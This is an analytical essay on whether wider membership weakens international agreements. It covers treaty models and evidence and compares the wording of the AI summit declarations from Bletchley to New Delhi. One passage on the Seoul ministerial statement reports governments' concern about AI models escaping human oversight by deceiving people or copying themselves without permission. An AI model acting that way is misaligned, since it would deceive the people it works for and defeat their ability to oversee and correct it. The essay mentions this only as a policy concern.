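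Where the members end up within this range depends on where they start. International agreements usually start from little or no restraint. If all 31 states join at once and tighten the limit step by step, they stop at the 21st state's preference. Twenty members want to go further, but the other eleven can stop them. The agreement is then in the hands of its reluctant members, although they are a minority. (A bold opening proposal might do better, since a state may prefer a limit that is too strict for its taste to no limit at all.)

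Sequential construction means starting an agreement with its most willing members and admitting others later. If the ten strictest of the 31 states begin alone, they need seven votes to change the limit, so they tighten it to what the seventh-strictest state prefers. They then admit the others one at a time, strictest first. When there are 20 members, 13 want a more lenient limit, but they need 14 votes. From the 21st member on, there are enough votes to loosen it a little, and once all 31 have joined, the limit is what the 11th-strictest state prefers.

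The membership and voting rule are unchanged, but the limit is now at the strict end of the stable range. The two-thirds rule, which made the limit hard to tighten when everyone joined at once, now makes it hard to loosen.

According to Gilligan, Downs and colleagues propose admitting states to a treaty only as they become willing to accept its strict level of commitment. But a state that dislikes a treaty can stay out of it, unlike a region outvoted in a national parliament, which still has to obey the law. This is a weakness of the strategy, which depends on reluctant states changing their minds or on members having something that outsiders want.

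Researchers cannot easily tell from past treaties whether starting small makes agreements deeper, because governments do not choose at random between starting small and inviting everyone. They may start small where a few countries cause most of the damage and already have a cheap remedy, and invite everyone where they mainly want to express concern. Agreements that started small would then be deeper regardless of the order in which countries joined. Failures are also easy to miss, since an agreement that started small and never attracted other countries would probably not count as an example of sequential construction.

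### Different duties for different members

Gilligan traced the trade-off to the model's assumption that every member must adopt the same level of restraint. He noted that the trade-off also appears in a model without voting, in which a dominant state asks every member for the same percentage of its national income. Many real treaties have differentiated obligations, which vary from member to member. The Kyoto Protocol set a different limit on greenhouse gases for each country that had to cut them, and under the Montreal Protocol the United States, Japan and Canada all consumed different amounts of ozone-depleting chemicals.

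In Gilligan's own model, each state *i* chooses how much to pollute, *x*ᵢ. It would like to pollute by some amount *z*ᵢ itself and would like all the others to stop completely. Its welfare is

*U*ᵢ = −(*x*ᵢ − *z*ᵢ)² − (the sum of *x*ⱼ² over all other states *j*).

Without a treaty, each state pollutes at its own level *z*ᵢ, and all would be better off if they all cut back. One state drafts a treaty with a separate limit for each state it invites. If every invited state accepts, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, the old levels continue for a round, and a randomly chosen state makes the next proposal. If a member cheats on the treaty, the members punish it by returning to their old levels for a time. The drafter therefore has to offer each state just enough to make it sign and comply.

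In Gilligan's numerical example, four of five states want to pollute by 1 and the fifth by 2. He compared a treaty among all five with one that leaves out the fifth.

| Pollution by | No treaty | Treaty without state 5 | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, which drafts the treaty | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| States 2, 3 and 4, each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| State 5 | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

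Admitting the reluctant state, state 5, makes three of the other four cut pollution more. Even a slight reduction by state 5 benefits the others, so the treaty now gives them more than they need to be willing to sign. The drafter can therefore ask them for larger cuts, and because each of those cuts also benefits the other members, it can then ask for still more. The drafter keeps some of this extra benefit for itself by raising its own limit from 0.47 to 0.51. Gilligan proved that, in this model, adding a member never loosens the limits on any existing member except the drafter.

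One catch is that the state that most wants to pollute gets the easiest terms. State 5 cuts its pollution by a third, while states 2 to 4 cut theirs by 89%, because the old situation suited state 5 better and it needs more persuading.

The other is that state 5 would rather be left out. By Gilligan's measure, its welfare is −0.74 inside the treaty and −0.55 outside it, where it benefits from the others' cuts without making any. It signs only because its refusal would stop the treaty for that round. Gilligan acknowledged this assumption as a limitation, since real treaties usually take effect once a certain number of states have ratified. A state that expects the others to go ahead without it has good reason not to sign.

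Gilligan also pointed out that the founders of several important institutions never worried about having too many members. GATT began with 23 members, which made up about 60% of the world's market economies and included India, one of the most protectionist. The Montreal Protocol took effect with 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of the world's consumption of CFCs, the main chemicals it restricts. That share mattered more for the ozone layer than the number of members, though advocates of starting small could also cite the protocol, since 29 is a small part of the world's states.

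The trade-off does appear where members need a single policy. A currency union has one money supply, so a member that tolerates high inflation affects all the others. Before creating the euro, European governments set conditions on deficits and inflation and discussed letting a "hard core" go first. When the European Community adopted a common external tariff, some members had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated.

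### Which treaty features put states off

If demanding treaties deter states from joining, fewer states should ratify them. Bernauer and colleagues tested this on 211 global environmental treaties open to any country. They compared each treaty's features with the number of ratifications it had by 2006, allowing for its age and subject.

| Feature of the treaty | Estimated change in ratifications |
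|---|---|
| Quantified targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | +6% (may be chance) |
| Enforcement | +6% (may be chance) |
| A procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Money or technical help for all members | +79% |
| Money or technical help for developing countries | +648% |
| A secretariat of its own | −34% |

Only the first row clearly supports the trade-off, and it measures something closer to precision than to depth. A treaty counts as having quantified targets if it states a number, however easy the number is to meet. The secretariat result may also reflect the trade-off, because treaties that set up their own secretariat tend to be more ambitious. Bernauer and colleagues expected monitoring and enforcement to deter states from joining but found no sign that they did.

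The very large figure for help to developing countries is harder to interpret. The poorest countries responded most strongly to offers of help, which suggests that the help mattered. But governments are also most likely to offer help in treaties that need nearly every country to join, so part of the effect may come from the kind of treaty. A treaty can at least combine help with strict terms. The Montreal Protocol has numerical targets, monitoring, enforcement and a fund for developing countries, and by the study's count 164 countries had ratified it.

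The study provides limited evidence about the trade-off for two reasons. Monitoring and enforcement in environmental treaties may be so weak that no government minds them. The data also cover only completed negotiations, so they do not show whether negotiators had already weakened a text to please hesitant states, or had given up on a treaty altogether. Bernauer and colleagues accepted that, for this reason, they had probably underestimated how much specific obligations deter states. They replied that if negotiators always gave every state what it wanted, treaties would attract similar numbers of ratifications, whereas the numbers in their data range from 1 to 180. This range shows that negotiators do not adjust treaties perfectly, but they may still adjust them a great deal.

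### When every newcomer gets a veto

GATT and the WTO provide more evidence about what happens to an agreement as it grows. Each member has its own tariff schedule, so by Gilligan's argument new members should not weaken the agreement. Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, suspected that they weaken it anyway, because both institutions work by consensus. Each new member can block new rules, and under GATT it could also block a ruling against itself. Governments that had lowered their tariffs could then protect their industries in ways the rules did not cover, such as keeping their currency undervalued.

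The study used a standard method for explaining how much one country imports from another to estimate how much more two countries trade when both are members of the institution. It then checked whether this extra trade shrank as the institution grew. The study defines depth as the extra trade that membership brings, not by what the rules require.

In their main analysis, which covers 1948 to 2012, GATT membership raised trade between two countries by about 20% when there were ten members. The effect shrank as others joined, and by the mid-1960s, when there were about 60 members, it was too small to distinguish from zero. When the WTO started in 1995 with 98 members, membership raised trade by nearly 50%, but this effect was no longer detectable by about 2005, when there were 148 members. Preferential trade agreements, which usually link a few countries, raised trade by about 50% on average.

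The pattern is less clear with other methods. When pairs of countries with no trade are also counted, GATT has no effect at any size, though the WTO's effect still fades as it grows. With a different dataset, GATT's effect shrank but never disappeared, and GATT and the WTO raised trade more than the preferential agreements did. Bearce and Eldredge published the study under the same title and still concluded that GATT and the WTO were most effective when smallest.

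Membership also grew in almost every year, so the effect of more members is hard to separate from anything else that made membership less valuable over time. The analysis removes trends in each country's total imports and exports, but not a general decline in what two countries gain from both being members. For example, if a country lowers its tariffs for outsiders as well as members, membership looks less effective even though trade is freer.

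The formal achievements of GATT and the WTO also count against a simple trade-off between the number of members and the strength of an agreement. Bagwell, Bown and Staiger (2016) noted that the two institutions completed eight rounds of negotiations over nearly seventy years, cutting the average tariff on industrial goods to below 4% while membership rose from 23 to 161. The ninth round, which began in Doha in 2001, stalled. The eighth succeeded with about a hundred members, but it took more than eight years and, according to Bearce and colleagues, heavy pressure from the United States and the European Community.

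The findings are consistent if we distinguish what members must do from who can change those duties. When members can have different duties, a reluctant country can join without weakening what the others have already promised. But if that country also gains a veto, it can stop the others from promising more later. Gilligan's model covers the founding and enforcement of an agreement, but not later attempts by members to tighten it.

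### A case for broad, shallow and short-lived agreements

Even where adding signatories weakens an agreement, the broader, weaker agreement may be better. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Van Long (2022), in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, modelled agreements to build up a shared benefit over time, such as progress against climate change. When signatories cooperate only partially, a coalition can start small and become large, and governments must choose between narrow agreements that are deep and long-lasting and broad ones that are shallow and short-lived. In the model, the broad agreements produce more total welfare, and no country is worse off under them.

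The result fits problems in which small contributions add up. If a short agreement prevents a tonne of carbon dioxide from being emitted, that tonne stays out of the air after the agreement ends. Some AI safety work is similar, since research that governments share during a brief agreement stays useful afterwards. But if a pause in training large models lapses, developers can resume where they stopped, perhaps with better chips. And if one company can build a catastrophic system by itself, slight restraint by a hundred others doesn't offset its actions.

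### One wording for all, or duties scaled to the developer

None of these studies is about AI, but the difference between uniform and separate duties applies to AI texts too. A declaration that sets the same duties for every government in the same words resembles the voting model. As with any consensus text, the most reluctant participant determines how demanding it is, so who takes part matters more than how many do. A government with no frontier developer on its territory gives up little by agreeing to strict rules for training. Fifty such governments could join without weakening the text if they were at least as willing as the others, while one that hosts a leading company and wants no limits could leave it with no real commitments. The fifty would also add little, since few of them would have anything to change.

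Red lines are meant to bind every state equally. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons would be pointless if each nuclear power negotiated its own degree of compliance. Gilligan's solution of letting commitments vary by state therefore doesn't work for such rules, and campaigners who want every major power to sign will probably face pressure to define the forbidden act more narrowly.

Other rules can vary by country. A treaty could require governments to license training runs above a set amount of computing power, which would affect only the few countries where such runs take place. Countries that host large data centres could report who uses them. The rest might promise not to admit developers fleeing the rules elsewhere, and receive test results and technical help in return. If a country without large data centres joined such a treaty, the licensing rule would not become looser for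 anyone else.

In Gilligan's example, the state that most wants to pollute gets the lightest duties. A treaty scaled to frontier training would instead place the heaviest duties on the United States and China, which have the most to lose from them. Both could demand easier terms or stay out. The United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, even though the treaty included a limit drawn up specifically for it. In the pollution example, a lenient limit for the worst polluter is worth accepting because the other states' deep cuts lower the total. With AI, most of the danger may come from the countries that would get the lenient terms, in which case strict commitments from the others would achieve much less.

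Drafters also need to distinguish differences in duties that the parties negotiated from those that arise because each party sets its own. If every government must take "appropriate" measures, their duties will vary, but each can choose what it would have done anyway, which is its own *z*ᵢ in Gilligan's model. Such wording can attract as many signatures as a differentiated treaty, but it has none of that treaty's depth.

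The ratification data suggest that negotiators should also be careful about which clause they give up to gain a signature. An exact threshold probably reduces support. Monitoring may reduce it less than negotiators fear. However, an inspector in a data centre would see commercial and military secrets, and few environmental treaties require anything so intrusive. Help with testing could attract poorer countries, but it would do little to persuade the leading developers' home governments.

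Sequential construction also needs a text that stays in force until the members agree to change it, which a one-off declaration does not provide. Under a standing treaty, consensus protects existing strict terms because any member that wants to keep them can block an attempt to loosen them. When governments draft a new declaration at each summit, a member that blocks weaker wording gets no new declaration, and it cannot enforce the old one.

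## How the summit texts changed from Bletchley to New Delhi

The international AI summits produce declarations of this one-off kind. Governments have met four times since 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, in Seoul, in Paris and in New Delhi. The 28 states that endorsed the first declaration warned of catastrophe. The latest has 90 endorsements and does not contain the word "risk". This fits the broader-deeper trade-off, but the hosts and some of the most important governments also changed from summit to summit, so the extra signatures may have had little to do with the weaker wording.

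### Five texts from four summits

There are five texts to compare because leaders and ministers signed separate ones in Seoul.

| Text | Who endorsed it | Catastrophe or loss of control | Main verbs | Dated task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 states and the EU, including the United States, Britain and China | Both | "resolve", "affirm", "encourage" | Meet again in 2024 |
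| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 states and the EU, including the United States and Britain but not China | Neither | "recognize", "support", "note" | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 states and the EU, including the United States and Britain but not China | "Severe risks", including models that evade human oversight | "recognize", "plan", "resolve" | Proposals on risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
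| Paris statement, February 2025 | 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the United States or Britain | Neither | "recognize", "commend", "note" | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 90 states, the EU and a UN agency, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia | Neither | "recognize", "take note" | None |

The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the plainest warning. The signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models, and thought it could come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control". But they committed themselves to very little, resolving to cooperate more closely and to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the dangers. The short document uses "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" five times, and its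 only date is the year of the next meeting, so a government could have kept its commitments by sending a delegation to that meeting in Seoul.

The Australian Department of Industry's copy, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), contains both Seoul texts. On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration that did not mention catastrophe or losing control of AI. They supported one another's efforts to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and study their dangers. In an annex, they expressed a "shared ambition" to link these institutes in a network. They also wrote that they "note" the safety promises companies made at the same summit.

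The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which is the most exact of the five texts. They wrote that a model could pose severe risks if it helped non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons. They also worried about models that might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless someone reduced them, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, which was less than nine months away.

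The Paris statement contains no such proposals, nor the word "threshold". In the copy published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories praise the two earlier summits and add, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". When diplomats "note" a promise, they acknowledge that it exists without endorsing it or taking it on themselves. The verb alone is poor evidence that governments had retreated, because the leaders in Seoul had also used it for the companies' promises. The choice of risks is better evidence, because the Paris signatories undertook to keep addressing only one, the risk to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation. Safety otherwise appears in lists, one of which also includes gender equality, linguistic diversity and intellectual property.

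In the Paris statement, governments were more specific than before about development and energy, but vaguer about safety. Nine governments founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. Signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and repeated an earlier promise to start an independent scientific panel at the United Nations. The UN had announced the panel by the time of the New Delhi summit.

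The New Delhi declaration is vaguer than the earlier summit texts about nearly everything. Only one of its seven themes concerns whether AI systems are secure and trustworthy (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The endorsers "take note" of something six times, usually a charter or set of principles that others had drawn up, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times. The declaration omits the words "safety", "governance" and "human rights", all of which were in the Paris statement.

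At Bletchley, governments wrote that deepening "our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In the corresponding phrase of the New Delhi declaration, they wrote that deepening "our understanding of the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important".

### How many countries endorsed the New Delhi text

Press reports gave totals between 86 and 91, mainly because some reporters counted organisations as countries and because states kept joining. On 21 February 2026, two days after the date on the declaration, the Indian IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw announced 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The paper's headline gave the total as 88 countries. Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*, made the same mistake and named the EU as one of the countries.

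Three days later, Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, bringing the total to 91, as IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported. That total included two organisations, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency, so the number of countries was 89. The ministry's list now has 92 entries, so one more state has joined since, making 90 states and two organisations.

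The Paris figures also need care, because the Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) numbers 58 countries but lists Estonia twice. The Canadian list includes Estonia once and adds Cambodia, so its total is also 58. The French release also lists 15 organisations, including the company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po.

Of the 28 states that warned of catastrophic harm at Bletchley, 26 (all but Nigeria and Türkiye) endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains no such warning. Endorsing it does not mean that a government has withdrawn its earlier warning, and some of the 26 may have regarded New Delhi as a meeting about a different subject. Still, none of them considered the omission reason enough to withhold its endorsement.

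### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris

The American government did not explain its refusal on the day, Reuters reported. Vice-President JD Vance came close in his speech to the summit, when he said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. But he was describing his government's general policy and did not say which sentences in the text it objected to.

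A spokesperson for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told reporters that Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest", a reason that could justify any decision. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that the government also complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance. The government's other objection was that the statement avoided the harder questions about national security.

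If both governments meant what they said, the Americans feared too much regulation and the British wanted a more definite text, so the French hosts could hardly have satisfied one without further annoying the other.

A year later, both endorsed the New Delhi text. American policy had not obviously softened. The Deccan Chronicle reported that the US delegation used the summit to warn against centralised global control of AI. But the text had changed. The Paris signatories had made "coordination in international governance" one of their priorities, whereas the New Delhi endorsers promised to respect national sovereignty and recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". The simplest explanation for the American endorsement is that the new wording left little for US officials to dislike, though the change in wording doesn't prove this.

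Britain refused to sign the Paris statement because, it said, the text was too vague. By that standard it should have refused the New Delhi text too, which is less clear about governance and has only a sentence or two on security, but it signed. Either vagueness was never Britain's main objection, or it mattered less once Washington was willing to sign.

### Did the extra signatories weaken the texts?

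The totals give the claim some support, since the two texts with the most endorsers also contain the least about safety. But they are also the two most recent, so anything else that changed after mid-2024 could equally explain the pattern. With only five texts, comparing totals cannot separate the effect of the number of endorsers from the effect of time.

The two days in Seoul allow a comparison of small and large groups, because the number of signatories changed overnight while the hosts stayed the same. The ten leaders who signed on the first day came from wealthy countries, most of them American allies. The next day, a group almost three times as large, which included India, Indonesia, Kenya and Saudi Arabia, described the dangers in more detail and set itself a deadline. Seoul therefore shows that a small group of like-minded countries won't necessarily produce a strong text, though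 it isn't evidence that large groups write better ones, since leaders often sign general statements and leave the details to ministers.

Nothing in the wording of the summit texts suggests that China was the obstacle to exact language. China endorsed neither Seoul text, including the ministers' more exact one, but it had joined other governments at Bletchley in warning of catastrophe and loss of control, and it later endorsed the Paris and New Delhi texts.

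The change from Bletchley to Paris does not fit the trade-off between strong wording and wide support well. The Paris statement dropped the warnings, yet it still lacked the support of the United States, where most frontier developers are based, and Britain, the home of Google DeepMind. Four other Bletchley states (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) are also missing from the Paris list. The total number of signatories still doubled, but states such as Djibouti and Monaco do not host frontier developers. Among the actors that matter for frontier AI, the Paris statement probably had narrower support than the Bletchley one.

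A defender of the trade-off can reply that the hosts softened the statement to keep American support, but lost it anyway. The timing leaves this open. On 7 February 2025, four days before the refusals became public, EU delegations received a draft, the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), whose safety paragraph is identical to the final one. The hosts therefore did not weaken that paragraph in response to the public refusals, but they may have done so earlier, because of private objections or because they expected some. Donald Trump had been back in office for less than three weeks, and only drafts from before his return could show whether the French had ever planned a stronger warning.

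The step from Paris to New Delhi fits much better. The United States and Britain came back, and the text lost its language about governance and safety. Here, too, officials had settled the wording before they knew who would sign. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft from nine days before the date of the adopted declaration, matches the adopted text almost word for word but has the letters A, B and C in place of the endorsing countries' names. The draft was already a revised version, so governments had presumably given their views on it by then. The states that joined after the summit, such as Bangladesh and Guatemala, cannot have weakened the text, because it was already finished.

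Most of the 64 new names on the New Delhi list probably made no difference either. No record suggests that countries such as Bhutan or Fiji objected to a sentence about catastrophe, though Russia and Iran, which were also new, might have. The most reluctant participant can also be an old one that has changed its mind. The United States had endorsed the Bletchley warnings under Joe Biden, but by 2025 it had a president who wanted far fewer rules for AI companies, and any host who needed its signature had to write a text he would accept. If hosts did weaken the texts to gain support, they probably did so for that one very important signature, and a summit with thirty participants would have had to do the same.

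The Finnish and Norwegian call of September 2026 lacked that signature and could ask for mandatory testing, as expected from the trade-off. But its two initiators, unlike the hosts in Paris and New Delhi, chose frontier safety as their subject from the start.

### What the hosts wanted

The rival explanation is that each host wrote about what it cared about. The meetings' names changed from "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley to "AI Action Summit" in Paris and "AI Impact Summit" in New Delhi. South Korea had already widened the agenda in 2024 by adding innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety. In their *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the French organisers said they wanted to demystify AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality", and promised to show 50 projects in the public interest. They did not say which fears they regarded as science fiction, but people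 who worry about losing control of AI have had their concerns described that way before.

India co-chaired the Paris summit before hosting the one in New Delhi, so it helped shape both texts. It wanted wider access to AI for developing countries and investment for itself. Companies promised to invest more than $250 billion in India around the time of the New Delhi summit, according to the Deccan Chronicle. Company promises about AI itself had moved in a similar direction. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* describes one made in New Delhi on how well models perform in under-represented languages. A host seeking investment from AI companies has little reason to open the text with a warning that their products could be catastrophic, whether 20 or 90 states will sign.

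The hosts' priorities explain the Paris text better than the trade-off does, but they explain the New Delhi text less well. India could have pursued access and investment and still kept a sentence on safety, as the French had, and its stated aims didn't require it to drop the word "governance". The American position explains those omissions more easily. Most likely, the hosts' priorities pushed safety to the margin in Paris, and the wish to have the United States back led to the removal of what was left a year later. The number of signatories probably explains very little of either change.

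The explanations also overlap, because a host's aims include how many countries it wants to take part. The Indian government pointed out that earlier summits, including the one in Paris, had failed to reach consensus. A host that measures success by consensus will choose subjects on which nobody disagrees. It will leave controversial clauses out of the draft, trading stronger commitments for wider support before any delegate has objected.

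The early texts also had little substance to lose. The Bletchley signatories gave an accurate warning and promised to meet again, so the later texts mostly dropped a description of the danger and removed hardly any duties. The exception is the ministers' plan for thresholds, which required work that governments might not otherwise have done and that outsiders could have checked on a known date. Its disappearance in Paris is the clearest loss of substance in the series. A warning can still help someone hold a government to its words later, but only if that government still accepts them as its own.

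### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, names two priorities. The first is AI as a source of prosperity. The second, the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, brings back the word "safe".

The early plans otherwise resemble those of the previous two hosts. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, wants above all to make Switzerland attractive to AI companies, according to cash's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz* (2026) [Rösti wants AI summit as framework for debate in Switzerland]. He favours some regulation, but as little as possible. During a visit to New Delhi in October 2026, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, promised "continuity between the two summits", according to The Tribune's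 *President Guy Parmelin hails India's leadership at AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

Others in Switzerland want more. Experts and officials whom ICT4Peace, a Geneva peace foundation, consulted were frustrated with summits that end in principles and no action, according to its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap GenAI Zurich Checkpoint Report* (2026). In early October, members of every group in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, asked the government to put extreme risks at the centre of the summit. They wanted verifiable results instead of non-binding declarations of intent, according to Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA* [Switzerland must put risks at the heart of the AI summit].

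By 13 November the government had rejected a motion calling for international rules on severe AI risks, although it shared part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) [Federal Council rejects first motion on AI summit]. On 19 November it said it was willing to accept the cross-party group's motions, but gave no reasons. These would oblige it to work at the summit towards internationally agreed minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, and to support a network for independent evaluation and verification, according to cash's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an* [Federal Council accepts call for leadership on AI safety]. The National Council still has to vote on them. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member and one of the sponsors, wrote in Inside IT's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*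 [The Geneva AI summit must deliver results] that the government had hesitated at first and then developed an appetite.

Accepting the motions would commit Switzerland to try, but it would not bind other governments. If the Swiss seek a declaration that everyone will sign, they will face the same problem as India, because minimum standards for the most capable models would apply mainly to American and Chinese companies.

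Two features of the plan could help them. Switzerland intends to invite mainly the ministers responsible for AI instead of heads of state and government, which Rösti said would allow "concrete" discussions. Ministers did write the more exact text in Seoul, though that is only one case. Rösti also wants a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later, when the United Arab Emirates hosts the summit, according to Blick's *Albert Rösti pocht weiter auf minimale KI-Regulierungen* (2026) [Albert Rösti continues to insist on minimal AI regulation]. None of the earlier declarations came with a plan to revise it at the next meeting. Governments could then make the text stricter or looser, depending partly on the Emirates, which will not be obliged to continue the Swiss work.

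## How a weak promise might bind its signatory later

Most of the governments that warned of catastrophe in the Bletchley Declaration have since endorsed a text without that warning, but their names are still on the declaration. People who favour broad texts think the earlier warning could become useful again. They expect this to happen through entrapment, a six-step process in which critics quote the warning until a government finds it easier to act than to keep explaining why it hasn't.

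1. A government endorses a principle because doing so wins approval and costs nothing at the time.
2. The endorsement stays on the public record.
3. Critics quote it when the government's conduct does not fit.
4. The government is unwilling to reject the principle, so it has to defend its conduct on the critics' terms.
5. With each further statement in favour of the principle, open contradiction becomes more embarrassing.
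6. The government decides that acting is cheaper than continuing the argument.

Entrapment differs from persuasion in that the government never has to believe in the principle. The process can also stop at any step. If each of the last five steps follows from the one before 80% of the time, only about a third of endorsements end in action. If each follows half the time, about 3% do. These probabilities are invented, but they are a reason not to infer from one famous success that entrapment usually works.

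### Tactical concessions

The best-known account of entrapment is about governments that torture or imprison their opponents. In a 1999 book on eleven countries, Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink described a "spiral model" with five phases. A government first represses its critics, and news of this reaches campaigners abroad. When they protest, the government denies that outsiders have any right to judge it. If it begins to lose aid or standing under the pressure, it makes tactical concessions, such as freeing a few well-known prisoners or letting inspectors in. Later it officially accepts the norm against these abuses by ratifying treaties and changing its laws. In the last phase, officials follow the norm out of habit.

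Entrapment happens in the third phase. Rulers make tactical concessions because they expect to give up little, but the concessions give domestic opponents more room to organise. Once a government has let inspectors in, it also can no longer easily dismiss criticism as foreign interference, and has to argue about whether it meets the standard.

Governments can also go backwards. Tunisia's new president released prisoners and promised reform in the late 1980s, then cracked down harder a few years later. In a second book, from 2013, the three researchers paid more attention to why governments often fail to follow norms they have accepted, for example because they do not control their own police.

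In the spiral model, a government makes concessions because campaigners are already pressing it, and the same campaigners can then exploit those concessions. Most of the governments that signed at Bletchley faced little such pressure at home.

### How the European Union came to admit its eastern neighbours

The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig used a similar mechanism in 2001 to explain why the European Union (EU) opened membership to former communist countries. Most member governments had no economic reason to admit them, since the applicants were poor, would compete for subsidies, and had little to bargain with. The members would have preferred trade agreements, yet they began membership talks in 1998, and eight of these countries joined in 2004.

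The founders had given the endorsement long before. In their 1957 treaty, they called on the other peoples of Europe who shared their ideal to join them, and gave any European state the right to apply. Western leaders kept praising European unity throughout the Cold War. This required nothing of them, because no country under Soviet control could take up the offer.

After 1989, Polish, Czech and Hungarian leaders took these words at face value. They pointed out that Spain and Portugal had been let in for political reasons, despite their weak economies, and asked for the same treatment. Germany, Britain and the European Commission, which all favoured enlargement, used similar arguments. Jacques Delors, the Commission's president, complained of governments that made moving speeches about the east on Sunday and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

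The reluctant governments, above all the French, gave way in small steps. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland supporting their hopes of joining. The Hungarian prime minister then said publicly that he trusted the French president's word, which made it harder for France to go back on it. The Commission put the goal of membership into draft trade agreements without authority from the member states, and none of them formally objected. Governments gave up little or nothing at the time of each step, so one that refused would have had to say openly that it opposed enlargement itself.

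Schimmelfennig considered the replies open to opponents of enlargement. They could not reject the principle of a united, democratic Europe without disowning the basis of their own membership. They could suspect Britain of wanting to enlarge the union in order to weaken it, but not Germany, which also wanted closer integration. They could say that the applicants weren't ready, which was true in the early 1990s but was no reason to refuse them membership later.

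The opponents stopped objecting to enlargement in public but did not change their minds. They fought over details, so that even minor trade concessions took hard bargaining. Voters did not force them to give way either, since in surveys of the member states only Hungary's and Poland's accession had majority support. Other governments were the audience that mattered, which is encouraging for AI declarations, since few voters will ever read them.

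The evidence for entrapment here is indirect. Schimmelfennig relied on speeches and official documents, and conceded that he could not observe what governments privately thought. His main sign of entrapment was that opponents kept quiet, but governments also keep quiet when they don't mind much or expect to block a plan later. Germany, the EU's largest member, also had strong reasons of its own to want stable neighbours.

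Turkey's experience was different. A 1963 agreement offered it the prospect of membership, and the EU opened talks in 2005, but by 2018 the member governments had declared the talks at a standstill. As Turkey's government became more authoritarian, opponents of its membership could appeal to the same democratic principles that had helped Poland.

Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, has argued much as the Poles and Czechs did. Ukraine applied to join the EU five days after Russia invaded in 2022, and whenever the application met an obstacle, he appealed to the EU's own rules and values, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*. The EU made Ukraine a candidate within four months, but fear of Russia could explain that speed as well as an earlier promise could. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024) debated whether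 the theory still fits a Europe at war in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*.

### When the target has an acceptable reply

Turkey's opponents escaped because they had an answer that others could accept. Krebs and Jackson (2007) centred their theory on this in *Twisting tongues and twisting arms*. They advised researchers to study what politicians say, in what setting and to whom, instead of guessing at motives that nobody can observe.

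In Krebs and Jackson's model, a claimant and an opponent argue in front of a public. The opponent can dispute the claimant's description of the situation, or accept it and deny that the demand follows. If the public would accept neither reply, the opponent has to give in, whatever he privately thinks. They call this rhetorical coercion.

Their main example is the Druze, an Arabic-speaking minority in Israel whose men must serve in the army, unlike most other Arab citizens. Jewish politicians had long treated military service as proof of loyalty and a basis for full citizenship. When Druze leaders demanded equal treatment because they served, the politicians could not belittle that service without contradicting their own position. They conceded the principle of equal treatment, although the Druze continued to complain about unequal funding. Muslim and Christian Arabs, most of whom did not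 serve, could not use the same argument.

Critics who quote a government's words therefore need to anticipate its reply. If it promised to act "as appropriate", it can say that action was not appropriate, without rejecting the principle or admitting a breach. The process then stops at the fourth step.

### The Helsinki Final Act

The strongest evidence for entrapment comes from the Final Act of a security conference in Helsinki, which the United States, Canada and almost every European state signed in August 1975. The text had no legal force. Soviet leaders had wanted for years to confirm the borders drawn after the Second World War, and the signatories promised not to violate one another's frontiers. In return, western governments insisted on a principle of respect for human rights, including freedom of thought and religion, and on passages about travel, divided families and access to information.

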